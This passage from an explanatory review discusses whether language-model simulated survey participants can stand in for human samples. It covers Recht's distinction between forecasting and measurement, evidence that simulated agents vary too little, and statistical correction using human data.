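The human sample must be large enough to estimate the error. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the planning formulas were least accurate with fewer than about 25 people. Even with a large sample, the method is unbiased only on average, so any one estimate can be wrong. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough people to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied with the human answers alone, which will often be the case at a correlation of 0.2.

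### The dispute over replacing people

Some sceptics object to simulated participants even when their answers predict real outcomes well. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates forecasting from measurement. An election forecast can be checked against the vote count, and a forecaster can use any model that works without talking to voters. A poll is supposed to measure the public's current opinion, and Recht sees no reason to think that a chatbot's answers measure it.

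Recht accepts that language models are excellent at prediction, citing Vivalt's results, but objects that simulated people show no diversity within a category. For example, a simulation would give identical answers for every blogging professor of computer science aged 40 to 49. Recht leaves open whether the model or the questions cause this, and also asks whether we should trust the online panels that researchers compare simulations with.

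*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* raises a similar objection about whole groups. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 chose the numbers most popular with people, such as 33 and 50, but chose less popular ones much too rarely. Of the 21 studies the paper reviews, most compared their simulations with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied enough. Most of those that checked found too little variation.

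The paper adds that when all agents behave alike, researchers can often calculate the group's behaviour without a simulation. A simulation is most useful when people differ, which is where language models are weakest. The paper therefore recommends that researchers claim only qualitative patterns in the group as a whole when their agents vary too little.

A few defenders of simulation argue that it can replace human samples. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) argues that a well-calibrated model can replace human experiments in many prediction and decision tasks if certain conditions hold. But in a new setting, a researcher would usually need human data to check whether the model is well calibrated.

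Most defenders of simulation don't claim that it can replace human subjects. Ashokkumar and colleagues conclude that language models can add to experimental methods, for example by helping researchers pilot studies and choose treatments. Van Loon and Kanopka call replacing human subjects unreliable and mainly study how to combine predictions with human data. Jacy Reese Anthis argues in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* that social science needs tools that can keep pace with technology and society, and that another year of work could improve simulations substantially.

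Statistical correction partly answers Recht's objection about measurement, because the level of the estimate comes from real people. However, the estimate still carries any bias in the survey panel, and correction can't make up for a lack of diversity among the agents. If agents with the same demographics all give the same answer, they can't reduce the variance more than demographics alone could. A researcher can test whether a simulation does better than demographics alone by correcting the same human sample twice, once with the agents' answers and once with a regression on demographics, and comparing the margins of error.
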